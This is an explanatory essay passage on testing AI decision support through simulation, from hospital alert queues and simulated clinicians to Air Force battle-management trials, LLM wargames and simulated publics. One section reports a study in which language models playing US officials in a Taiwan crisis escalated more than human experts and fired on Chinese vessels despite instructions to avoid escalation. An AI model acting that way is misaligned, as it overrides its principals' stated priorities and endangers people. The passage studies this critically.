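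That figure would be much less reliable if the hospital had pooled its cases. The alert fires correctly for 40 patients, 28 of whom staff would notice anyway. Nurses might act on 90% of the alerts for those 28 patients and only 40% of the alerts for the other 12. The average would still be 75%, but the alert would lead nurses to act on about five patients they would otherwise have missed, instead of the nine implied by the average.

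## What can be simulated without human participants?

The estimate of nine extra patients seen early assumes that staff can answer every alert. Suppose they have time for only 90 of the 135 and take them in random order. Each alert then has a two-in-three chance of being answered, so the calculation becomes:

12 × (90/135) × 0.75 = 6 extra patients seen early, per 1,000

A third of the benefit is lost, although the alert's accuracy and the nurses' judgement are unchanged. Unnecessary calls to doctors also fall, from 19 to about 13, because a third of the false alarms go unopened.

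This calculation uses the total of 135 alerts and ignores when each one arrives. On a ward, alerts come at uneven times, a nurse who is busy with one can't answer the next, and an answer three hours late may be useless. The hospital can account for this by building a computer model of the ward, which needs no human participants. Researchers have also written programs that replace the nurse or the patient.

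### How discrete-event simulation works

A discrete-event simulation is a model of a service in which a clock jumps from one event to the next, such as an alert firing or a nurse becoming free. The program keeps a list of future events, a queue of waiting people or tasks, and a count of available resources.

Suppose one nurse answers all the alerts on a ward, and each takes her 20 minutes. Four alerts fire in a morning.

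| Alert | Fires | Nurse starts | Nurse finishes | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:20 | 0 minutes |
| B | 9:05 | 9:20 | 9:40 | 15 minutes |
| C | 9:10 | 9:40 | 10:00 | 30 minutes |
| D | 10:30 | 10:30 | 10:50 | 0 minutes |

At 9:00 the nurse is free, so the program marks her as busy and adds "finish A" to the list of events for 9:20. The clock then jumps to 9:05, when B fires. She is busy, so B joins the queue, and C joins it at 9:10. At 9:20 the program takes B from the queue and schedules its finish for 9:40. It continues this way until no events are left.

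The nurse was busy for only 80 of the 110 minutes, but the average wait was still 11 minutes. If nurses dismiss any alert more than 20 minutes old, alert C is missed. A test set could show that alert C was correct, but not that nobody would answer it in time.

In a full model, the program randomly draws arrival times, task durations and the nurse's decisions, using rates that the modellers supply. It repeats the run many times because any single day may be unusual. The modellers then run the same simulated patients through the ward without the alert and compare the results. This lets them see both Y(D(1)) and Y(D(0)) for the same patient, which is impossible with real people and possible here only because the modellers wrote the rules that produce both outcomes.

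For very simple services, a formula does the same job. If one nurse answers alerts that arrive at random, and most take her a short time but a few take much longer (an exponential distribution), then:

average wait = average handling time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of her time that the alerts take up. If an alert takes 20 minutes to handle on average, the average wait is 20 minutes when she is busy half the time, 80 minutes at 80%, and three hours at 90%. An eighth more alerts would take her from 80% to 90%, so a slightly more sensitive setting could more than double the wait. If alerts arrive faster than she can answer them, as on the invented ward, the formula no longer applies and the queue grows until staff start dropping alerts. Simulation is useful for services that no such formula fits, with several nurses, shift changes and urgent cases that jump the queue.

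The hospital has to get the model's inputs from several sources. It can get the timing of alerts from old records or a silent trial, and the handling times by watching staff at work. The chance that a nurse acts on an alert (75% for the 12 relevant patients and 20% for false alarms) comes from the simulation with human nurses. The estimate of how much an early call helps a patient has to come from medical research or expert opinion, and it is often the least reliable number in the model.

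With these inputs, the hospital can try out changes before it buys anything. Suppose a higher threshold would make the alert fire for 90 patients instead of 135 and still catch 10 of the 12 patients whom staff would otherwise miss. Staff could answer all 90 alerts, so they would see 7.5 extra patients early (10 × 0.75) instead of six. If the alert now caught 36 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 72%. A hospital that chose the threshold by sensitivity alone would therefore choose the lower one, which helps fewer patients.

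### How often researchers do this

*In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found at least 886 studies from the past three decades that developed or evaluated clinical decision support. Fewer than 3% simulated its effect on the wider path of care. The paper examined 21 of these simulation studies in detail, 15 of them from the United States.

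Six of the 21 used discrete-event simulation. Another four used state-transition models, in which patients move with set probabilities between a few states of health, such as "early cancer" and "late cancer". These models suit slow diseases, where how the illness develops over years matters more than queues.

In two of the studies, researchers only compared outcomes with and without the tool. In another 11, they also varied the inputs to see whether the answer changed. In the other eight, they used the simulation to improve the tool. For example, Rogers and colleagues looked for the threshold at which a sepsis model would cost the least, counting both false alarms and missed cases.

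Nineteen of the studies measured patient outcomes, ten measured features of the service such as waiting times, and six measured costs. None measured effects on staff, such as burnout, and only five used any information about staff as an input. This omission is strange because the number of alerts a nurse has to answer is one of the easiest things to get from such a model.

Dorosan and colleagues searched for studies in May 2023, so the share may have grown since. Seventeen of the 21 appeared between 2019 and 2023, which suggests growing interest. The search was also too early to cover most simulations that use language models.

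### An example from Stanford

One of the 21 studies, published by Michael Wornow and colleagues in 2023, introduced APLUS ML, a software library for this kind of simulation. Users describe a workflow as a series of steps, give each step a probability or a limit on capacity, and run patients' risk scores through it. The library then estimates whether a model's benefits would outweigh its costs in that workflow.

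The main example concerns peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. About half of the people who have it notice no symptoms, so doctors often miss it. Researchers had already built three models that estimate a patient's risk from health records, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. The question was how much each model would help at Stanford's clinics, where few specialists are available to treat the patients it identifies.

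APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* describes two workflows, which the researchers based on interviews with staff. In one, a central team of nurses reviews each day's scores and follows up with as many patients as it has time for. In the other, an alert appears in the patient's record during a visit, and the doctor may or may not read it. The simulation covers 500 days with about 35 patients a day, drawn from the records of 4,452 real patients.

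In the doctors' workflow, a patient whose score is above the threshold has to get through several steps:

- The doctor reads the alert (80% chance).
- The doctor orders a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm (95%).
- If the result is mildly abnormal, the doctor prescribes medication. If it is worse, the doctor refers the patient to a specialist.
- The patient follows up on the referral (80%).
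- The patient waits for a free appointment and gives up after 30 days.

A flagged patient who needs a specialist therefore has about a 61% chance (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8) of joining the queue for an appointment. The tutorial also mentions earlier studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors acted on only 4% of alerts, the chance would be about 3%, however accurate the model was.

The specialist sees six patients a week, two on each of three days. At 61%, ten flagged patients a week who need a referral are enough to fill the clinic, and a model that finds more than that only makes the queue longer.

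The researchers compared outcomes by giving each a value between 0 and 1 and multiplying the patient's remaining years of life by that value. Being healthy and getting no treatment has a value of 1.

| | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Moderate disease | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |
| Severe disease | 0.60 | – | 0.68 |

Surgery adds 0.08 for a patient with severe disease and subtracts 0.30 for one without disease, so among patients with the same life expectancy, one needless operation cancels the benefit of almost four necessary ones. The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on these values, which the researchers took partly from an earlier study and partly from clinicians' opinions.

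With their limited time, the nurses can start with the patients who have the highest scores, or they can pick at random among all patients above the threshold, as staff do on the invented ward. Starting with the highest scores is probably better for an undiagnosed disease. It might help less on the ward, because the patients with the highest scores may be the ones staff are already treating, as Kamran and colleagues found with the Epic sepsis model.

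APLUS tests an AI model in a simulated service and represents the people in that service only as numbers. In the tutorial, doctors ignore alerts at random, with the same probability for every patient, and the specialist always chooses the best treatment. Real doctors are more likely to act on some alerts than others, and the result can change a great deal if they mostly act on alerts that add nothing to what they already know.

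A simulation's results apply only to the workflow it models, and hospitals may later choose another. Stanford began using a model for this disease on 15 May 2025, building on work by Elsie Ross, one of the researchers behind APLUS. According to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025), flagged patients first answer questions about symptoms, either from staff or on an online form, and the doctor is notified only if they have some. Neither simulated workflow included this step. Screening for symptoms should reduce the load on doctors and specialists, but it also leaves out patients without symptoms, whom the simulated workflows could have found.

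Other researchers plan to use the library at an earlier stage. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* is a protocol for a tool that would detect a connective tissue disorder. It includes an APLUS simulation to estimate the tool's value before the team commits much money to introducing it.

### Replacing the clinician with rules

APLUS represents a doctor as a probability. Some researchers write more elaborate programs that take a case and the AI's advice and produce a decision, to study how people would use the tool without recruiting anyone.

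*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates how psychologists respond to AI estimates of the severity of a patient's depression and post-traumatic stress. It includes a working dashboard on which a psychologist could review these estimates next to a recorded interview. In the simulation, a "synthetic psychologist" accepts the estimates, raises them, lowers them or defers the decision. The study used 276 interviews and 48 combinations of display, time limit and attitude. Each combination was run 10,000 times, for a total of 480,000 simulated decisions.

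In their main result, synthetic psychologists' acceptance of the AI's estimates rose by 22.9 percentage points when overriding the AI required an extra click to confirm. Much of this increase comes from how the program works rather than from how psychologists behave. In the published algorithm, the synthetic psychologist draws an action at random, and if the action is an override whose probability is below a set level, the program changes it to an acceptance. This rule can only raise acceptance, and the size of the increase depends on the level the researchers set.

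The attitude assigned to the synthetic psychologist affected acceptance more than the click did. A synthetic psychologist inclined towards caution accepted about 94% of the estimates, while one inclined against escalating care accepted about 39%. This 55-point gap comes entirely from an assumption. Because there were so many runs, the margin of error around the 22.9 points is tiny, but it reflects only the random draws, not the chance that real psychologists behave differently.

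Higher acceptance is also good only if the AI is right, and the synthetic psychologist's choice doesn't depend on whether it is. The AI's probabilities for post-traumatic stress were badly calibrated, so more acceptance there could easily mean more mistakes. Cenacchi and colleagues concede that their simulated clinicians are simple, and recommend labelling such results as in silico and adjusting the program to match a small group of real clinicians. For now the system is most convincing as a software test, because it clicks through the real dashboard automatically and can find broken buttons and missing log entries before any psychologist uses it.

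Brown and colleagues' study of hidden predictions has a firmer basis, because the clinicians' first decisions were real and only their reactions to the AI were simulated using rules. A second model, the auditor, chose which predictions to hide. The researchers tried three auditors on two decisions in the Nashville and Boston emergency departments: triage (how urgent a new patient is) and discharge (whether to send a patient home). The table gives AUROCs for the realistic AI model, and the last column shows results with the best of the three auditors.

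| | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Auditor hides some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions lost some of the AI's benefit in triage, where it was more accurate than the clinicians. In discharge, the clinicians were more accurate, and showing them every prediction lowered the accuracy of their decisions to about the AI's level. The auditor prevented most of that loss, but in Boston clinicians would still have done better without the AI.

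The lesson that a hospital should compare the AI with its own staff before showing them its advice is sensible and agrees with the pooled experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. But the harm from bad advice could be smaller than the table suggests, because real doctors would probably reject some of the warnings that the simulated clinician always accepts, such as those about elderly patients. The researchers found that their results held when they varied the 20% acceptance rate for other patients, but they did not test changes to the rules themselves.

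The simulated clinician also doesn't react to a missing prediction. Brown and colleagues warn that real users might learn that a missing prediction means something, or might start to ignore a tool that appears only some of the time. Similarly, a nurse might take the absence of an alert as reassurance, and a simulation can't reveal that behaviour unless its rules already include it.

### Virtual hospitals and simulated patients

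Language models have made it possible to simulate much more of the setting. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) proposes a digital hospital with two parts. A "hospital engine" would keep track of beds, equipment and staff workload, and a "patient engine" would make each patient better or worse depending on the treatment. If the AI ordered too many scans for one patient, another might deteriorate while waiting. The designers could also add several emergencies at once or a computer failure.

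This would combine a model of the service with a model of the patient, which would fill a gap, since most tests of medical AI treat each case separately. However, it would test a language model acting on its own through the hospital's record system. A hospital that wants to know how its doctors would use the AI's advice would have to add simulated doctors, with all the problems just described. The simulator also seems to be at an early stage. mHealthSpot's *Medical AI gets its own flight simulator for training* reports that the researchers have built it, but the paper's abstract describes what it "would" do.

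Software for training doctors already includes virtual patients that respond to treatment. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) connected the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to one such package, Body Interact, and compared its performance with over 14,000 runs by medical students. This provides a human benchmark for the AI with little extra work. But the model again worked alone, so the comparison shows how it performs in the students' place, not whether it would help them.

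Two studies published in *Nature* in June 2026 tested MIRA, a system from German universities, and AMIE, which Google developed. MIRA works inside a simulated health record, where it can order tests, prescribe drugs and admit patients. According to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, it diagnosed about 87% of more than 500 emergency cases correctly, compared with 78% for a panel of six doctors. AMIE worked through 100 multi-visit cases. It matched 21 British general practitioners on clinical reasoning, and its treatment plans followed official guidelines more closely than theirs did.

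The AMIE study used human actors as patients. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the actors played them over three online text chats. The same actor played each case once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. This makes the comparison fairer than one between different patients, and an actor, unlike a fixed case file, can respond to unexpected questions. But a text chat doesn't allow a physical examination, and an actor follows a script about an illness he doesn't have.

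Both studies compare an AI alone with doctors alone. Neither includes the third arm of the earlier experiments, a doctor who uses the AI, so we can't tell whether a doctor with MIRA's advice would be right more than 78% of the time, or more than 87%. The pooled experiments suggest that a doctor with the AI would probably do better than the doctor alone and somewhat worse than the AI alone, but that result is an average over very different tasks.

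The Next Web also reports that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors did, which can make an accuracy score look better. In a study that takes one patient at a time, extra tests don't delay anyone else. In a discrete-event simulation, twice as many scans would lengthen the queue for the scanner and delay some patients' diagnoses. The same outlet notes that both systems ran on language models about two years old, and that newer ones would probably do better.

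Google's researchers refined AMIE partly through practice conversations with simulated patients, which risks producing a system that learns to talk to simulated patients and not to real ones. They have since tested it in a real clinic, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that no conversation with a real patient had to be stopped for safety reasons. This is encouraging about the most serious failures, but it is weak evidence that the conversations were useful.

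### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct check on simulated users in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and, separately, had a language model play the participant.

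| Who worked through the scenarios | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated user with a language model | 60.7% |
| Real user with a language model | Under 34.5% |
| Real person without one | 47.0% |

Simulating users predicted real users' performance better than testing the model alone, but the simulated users still did far better than real people. People who used the chatbot were worse at working out what was wrong with them than the control group, who did not use it. A developer who compared the simulated users' 60.7% with the control group's 47.0% would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot helps. Real users also chose the right kind of care less often than the models did alone, and no more often than the control group.

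The conversations suggest why. People often left out symptoms the model needed and did not always take up its correct suggestions. A language model that plays a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and tends to state the relevant facts clearly. It also reads the answer carefully, which a worried or bored person may not.

The study is a limited guide to the hospital's problem. Its participants were laypeople who imagined being ill, its models date from 2024, and a different prompt might have produced a more realistic simulated user. Trained nurses reading a short alert also have fewer opportunities to misunderstand than members of the public in an open conversation. But the study gives no reason to assume that a simulated nurse would be accurate, and the error could be in either direction.

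The hospital can test its simulated nurses by giving the same cases to them and to a few dozen real nurses, as it did with the 40 nurses in its own simulation. It should compare the results case by case, because two groups can have the same average and fail on different patients. Suppose the simulated nurses act on 95% of the important alerts and the real ones on 75%. With time for 90 of the 135 alerts, the model of the ward would predict 12 × (90/135) × 0.95, or 7.6, extra patients seen early instead of six. This check matters even more when [language models stand in for whole populations], as in some simulations of public policy, because there is often no group of real participants to compare them with.

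## Can simulation test AI advice on public policy and military crises?

A hospital can compare its simulated nurses with real ones, but a ministry that wants AI advice on an epidemic, or a military staff that wants it on a naval blockade, has far less to compare a simulation with. Such decisions are rare, each affects a whole country, and nobody can realistically randomise them. By the sample-size formula given earlier, showing a benefit of g = 0.5 takes about 63 crises handled with the AI and 63 without. A government that faced one comparable crisis a year, and chose at random whether to use the AI in each, would need 126 years.

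In a simulation, a government can give 20 teams the same crisis, change one detail at a time, and let them make bad decisions without hurting anyone. Past crises aren't enough to test AI advice, because there are few of them and a language model has probably read how the famous ones ended.

### Three uses of simulation

People use AI in simulated crises for three purposes that are easy to confuse.

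| Use | What the AI does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends plans to people, who decide | How advice changes people's decisions |
| Player | Takes the part of a leader or government | What the AI itself would choose |
| Population | Plays the people whom a policy affects | A simulated outcome for each policy |

Only an exercise that uses AI as an adviser tests decision support directly. It measures people's decisions with and without the tool, written as D(1) and D(0) in the first section. When the AI is a player, researchers learn what it would do in charge, which is weak evidence about what a minister would do after reading its recommendation. When the AI plays the population, the simulation is meant to supply Y, the outcome that follows from a decision.

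If a minister reads a simulated public's reactions before choosing a policy, the simulation is itself decision support. Someone should then test whether ministers choose better policies with it than without it.

### AI as adviser: the DASH experiments

The US Air Force held three exercises in 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each one, software teams spend two weeks in an unclassified building in Las Vegas, developing tools with battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers also work through simulated combat.

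| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Task | Work out which actions against a target or other object are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Plan a whole course of action |
| Speed | Average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools | Software made recommendations in under ten seconds | Software made plans in under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
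| Quality | Software's errors on par with people's | Software's accuracy on par with people's | 97% of the best tool's plans were usable, compared with 48% of people's |

All these figures come from the US military, which also ran the events. Henley reported the April and September results for an Air Force public affairs office in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). The July results come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

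The September figures compare the best tool alone (97%) with people alone (48%), so they do not measure how well a battle manager does with the tool. The 97% is also the top result from several teams, and the best of several scores tends to be partly luck. Henley does not give the number of plans or people behind either percentage, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

The comparison also put the human planners at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and given them an hour. Most knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a disabled Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. They worked with unclassified approximations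 of their usual data and had about 20 pages to read beforehand. The software received the same pages, but the company behind the 97% tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the text so its program could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

The result still has some value, because people in real crises also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and a program that retains all of it could help them greatly. But a comparison with experienced planners working on a familiar problem with their own data might have produced a very different result.

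The April event came closer to testing advice, because the published sevenfold improvement in speed is for battle managers working with the tools. They all handled a scenario without the tools first and then similar scenarios with them, so part of the improvement could come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could easily hide a small effect of the tools on mistakes. The organisers could have separated the effects of practice from those of the tools by having half the crews start with them.

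Generating many options quickly can also create work. In July, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who tried to read all of one program's options in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. If 90% were valid, about 30 of the 300 options for each problem would still be invalid. The published accuracy figures describe the software's options, but the outcome depends on which one the battle manager picks.

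In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the experiments, predicts that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine alone, and calls the tools "not perfect". The pooled experiments described earlier give a reason to doubt her prediction, because when the AI was better than the people, people with AI usually did worse than the AI alone. If the September scores are right, battle managers would be working with an AI that outperforms them.

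The published results also do not show whether operators would notice a bad plan, and people may be least prepared to catch failures in a tool that rarely fails. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (made-up outputs) in September, and the organisers, unlike the researchers in the medical simulations, did not report planting any errors.

According to DefenseScoop, a larger event in the series in May 2026 combined several kinds of tool, and Ohlund said early trends again showed much faster decisions, although the analysis was not finished. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes another event in July 2026, where teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate plans. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on workload at the latest event.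 Workload and speed are both worth measuring, but neither measures whether a crew's decisions are correct.

### AI as player: wargames

A wargame is an exercise in which people play leaders in a conflict and choose what to do as events unfold. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play US officials advising the president on a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon to protect American ships. In the second, they learned that the weapon had killed members of a Chinese maritime militia and had to choose a response. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate whole teams of players with similar backgrounds in 80 games.

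Across the two moves there were 21 possible actions. For 13 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. For GPT-4, this was true of eight actions. With only 21 human teams, the researchers could have missed fairly large differences, so these counts probably overstate the agreement.

The differences between the models and the experts were more informative. In the first move, the models were more willing to escalate than the experts, and GPT-3.5 was more inclined to let the weapon fire automatically. Adding the president's priorities to the instructions made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were all pacifists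 or all aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

Both models are now long out of date. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four exercises that instructors had already run with students at US universities. Three exercises concerned tensions in the Arctic, the Middle East and the Taiwan region, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu. In all but the wildfire exercise, they then discussed the results and chose again.

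In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as guessing. Each menu had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start from similar rules of thumb and diverge as a crisis gets more complicated. A simpler explanation for some of this divergence may be that the models lacked information. The students heard what the others did in the first round before making their second choices. The models apparently did not, since the published prompt had them choose for every country in both rounds and return all the answers together.

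Agreement with students is also a questionable target. Only one group played each country, so there is no way to tell how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree only half the time, a model with 54% agreement would already imitate students well. The students were also learning about foreign policy, so a choice that matches theirs isn't necessarily wise.

The study is more useful for revealing tendencies. In about a third of their explanations, the models mainly argued for stability and avoiding escalation, and they seldom reasoned in openly adversarial terms. But all six chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students tended to do. A ministry that asks such a model for advice should expect a cautious tone and assess the severity of the recommended action separately from its justification. The ministry still has to test the recommendation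 with officials to find out whether they would adopt it.

### AI as population: an evacuation

A government may care more about how the public will respond than about what its own officials will do. Researchers have simulated crowds for decades with agent-based models, in which each simulated person follows fixed rules, such as heading for the nearest exit. These models represent bottlenecks and collisions well, but they are worse at representing how people interpret a vague announcement or decide whom to trust. If a language model controls each agent, the agents can read messages, talk to one another and act on what they hear.

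*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes building such a simulation with a university's emergency preparedness team over more than a year. The team plans for emergencies ranging from floods to active shooters, and it chose to simulate graduation day, when thousands of students, relatives and staff gather. It usually started with last year's plan and improved it through discussion and reports on what had gone wrong. Members knew about agent-based models but had never used one, because they doubted that it could capture the details of their work. They also made no commitment to use the new simulation.

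Over five rounds of design, the researchers expanded the simulation to 13,000 agents that moved around and communicated under different emergency scenarios. The simulation eventually influenced how the team trained volunteers, planned evacuations and thought about infrastructure.

Li and colleagues conclude that three practices made the simulation useful. They started with scenarios that the officials could check against reality, because the officials took the results seriously only when they could verify the parts that mattered to them. They showed the officials early, imperfect versions, which prompted the officials to explain things nobody had written down, such as who relies on whom during an event. They also let the simulation and the emergency plan develop together, since each change in one raised new questions about the other.

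This case shows that a sceptical team can come to use a simulation like this. But it is one team's experience, reported by the researchers who built the tool, so it can't establish that other officials would respond the same way. It also doesn't show whether people would get out faster under the revised plans.

### Does a simulated public improve decisions?

A team at PayPal tested more directly whether simulating a population produces useful advice. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system that reads the documents behind a planned change to a product or policy, invents people the change would affect, and has them post and reply to one another. A language model then reads the discussion and recommends one of five actions: go ahead, revise, delay, release to some groups only, or go ahead with measures to limit the harm.

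They tested it on 50 real episodes, ten for each action. Four language models answered each case twice, once with only the title of the decision and once also with the simulated reaction. The researchers decided in advance to count the simulation as helpful if it raised accuracy by at least six percentage points on average and, for most of the models, corrected more answers than it made wrong.

| Model making the decision | Title only | Title and simulation | Change |
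|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% | +20 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% | +4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% | +2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% | −4 points |
| Average | 57.5% | 63% | +5.5 points |

The models gave 11 more correct answers out of 200 with the simulation, an average gain of 5.5 points. This was a null result by the rule Khedar and colleagues had set in advance, though one more correct answer would have been enough. They deserve credit for reporting it as null, because a rule set in advance is useful only if researchers keep to it when they just miss.

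They argue that the simulation helps most when a model does badly without it. But three of the four models started with similar scores, between 46% and 52%, and of these only GPT-5.2 gained much. Without it, the average gain is less than one point. The scores were also unstable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80% here but had scored 68% in an earlier session under nominally the same conditions. That 12-point difference is more than twice the average effect.

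Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret. The system built its simulated people from the documents describing the change, while the comparison arm had only a title, so a model could do better simply because the simulation contained details of the change. A fairer test would compare the documents alone with the documents plus the simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 also got 84% from titles alone, which suggests it may have memorized some of these public episodes, in which case the simulation could add little. The researchers had also used the model to help assign the correct answers.

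The simulated reactions looked better. In 16 cases where the researchers found records of the public's reaction, AI judges estimated that the simulation had anticipated 67% to 90% of people's real concerns. But the researchers did not measure how many of the simulated concerns were false, and a simulation that raised every possible concern would score 100%. Running the complete system made the recommendations worse, with accuracy between 14% and 40%. The system recommended measures to limit harm in 62% to 80% of cases, when it should have done so in 20%.

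The decision-makers in this test were also models. A product manager or a minister might benefit more or less than they did from the simulated discussion, and only a study with such people could show which.

### Only one policy happens

In each of Augur's 50 cases, the answer counted as correct was what the organisation ended up doing, which may not have been the best choice. The researchers could not find out what would have happened if the organisation had chosen differently, and the same problem affects every simulation of public policy.

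Suppose a ministry is choosing among three policies for persuading residents to leave a flood zone. A simulation predicts that 60% will leave under policy A, 70% under B and 80% under C. The ministry adopts C, and 72% leave. The table shows two possibilities that fit this result.

| Policy | Simulated | Truth if the simulation is 8 points too high throughout | Truth if it is right about A, 5 points too low for B and 8 too high for C |
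|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 62% | 75% |
| C (adopted) | 80% | 72% | 72% |

The simulation identified the best policy in one case despite its error, but led the ministry to the wrong one in the other. To choose well, the ministry needs to know how the policies' results differ, but it can observe only one of the three numbers. Even if exactly 80% had left, 85% might have left under B.

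A hospital also can't observe how a patient would have fared under a different treatment, but it can compare groups of patients. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that the usual ways around missing outcomes either fail or do not apply to these forecasts. Comparing lenient and strict bail judges, for example, requires many similar cases, but a country has only one government responding to a given flood.

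The problem is less severe for local and repeated decisions. If 30 towns use policy B and 30 use C, researchers can check whether the simulation predicted the difference in outcomes. They can also compare its predictions with the results of past policies, though a language model's training data may include those results. Such checks give some reason to trust the simulation on similar questions. Officials would most like to have a simulation for decisions that no government has faced before, but these checks do little to show whether it would be reliable there.

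### Who should be allowed to rely on a simulation?

Because technical checks may not catch a bad simulation, Luo, Arora and Guirado propose three conditions for letting one influence important decisions.

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. The data behind them partly reflect past discrimination, so developers should also check the results against what members of these groups report, and disclose what the model leaves out.
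- The people being simulated should take part. They should help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes before anyone builds the model, and have a formal chance to dispute how officials interpret the results.
- Someone must be accountable. The public record should name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, someone independent should validate it, and people whom the decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

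Even an accurate simulation needs these conditions, because it can also be dangerous. One example in the paper is a simulated crowd at a large event, much like the graduation simulation. Emergency planners could use it to find dangerous bottlenecks, but so could an attacker. A government could use a model of immigrants' responses to policy either to improve services or to make deportations more effective.

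Luo, Arora and Guirado also worry about what happens to a provisional result after it enters the official record. Suppose the flood ministry notes in 2026 that "about 80%" of residents will leave under policy C, with a warning that the figure is uncertain. Two years later, another team adjusts its new model to give roughly the same figure. Officials now have two models that agree, and the warning has probably disappeared, although nobody has collected new evidence. If the ministry had adopted policy A instead, it would have no real result for policy C to correct the error.

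The paper argues for its conditions but doesn't test whether they lead to better decisions. Participation seems likely to catch some errors. For example, residents of the flood zone may know that many households have no car, a fact a modeller could easily miss. But residents can't see what the ministry's rejected policies would have done either, and people often mispredict how they would act in an emergency. The paper treats any disagreement between the model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That is reasonable when the reports describe past experience, but when they are predictions, the model could occasionally be right.

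### Finding gaps without forecasting

Supporters of policy simulation can cite Li and colleagues, who hold that a simulation can help officials examine their assumptions and find blind spots in emergency planning without predicting what will happen. If simulated families keep walking back into a stadium to find their relatives, officials may realise that they have not arranged a meeting point. They can confirm this by reading their own plan, without knowing whether 5% or 30% of real families would turn back.

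The reply holds when people can verify the gap without trusting the simulation and the remedy is cheap enough to justify even if the problem is unlikely. A meeting point costs almost nothing, so a false alarm does little harm. If the simulation led planners to consider a second bridge costing several million dollars, they would need to know how often the existing one would be blocked and how many people a new one would save. They would again need a forecast that is hard to check.

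The argument also fails if officials use the simulation to rank policies, or take a run with no problems as evidence that a plan is safe. By the AI judges' estimates, Augur's simulated public missed between 10% and 33% of the concerns that real people raised. A simulation can add concerns to a team's own list, but others may still be missing from both.

Officials might find the same gaps by walking through the stadium or talking to the volunteers, which would be cheaper than running 13,000 agents. Researchers could test this by giving several planning teams the same flawed evacuation plan, letting half the teams use the simulation, and having outside experts count the real flaws each team finds. The teams would use the simulation for advice but make the decisions themselves, and the researchers could score them without knowing how any crowd would behave.

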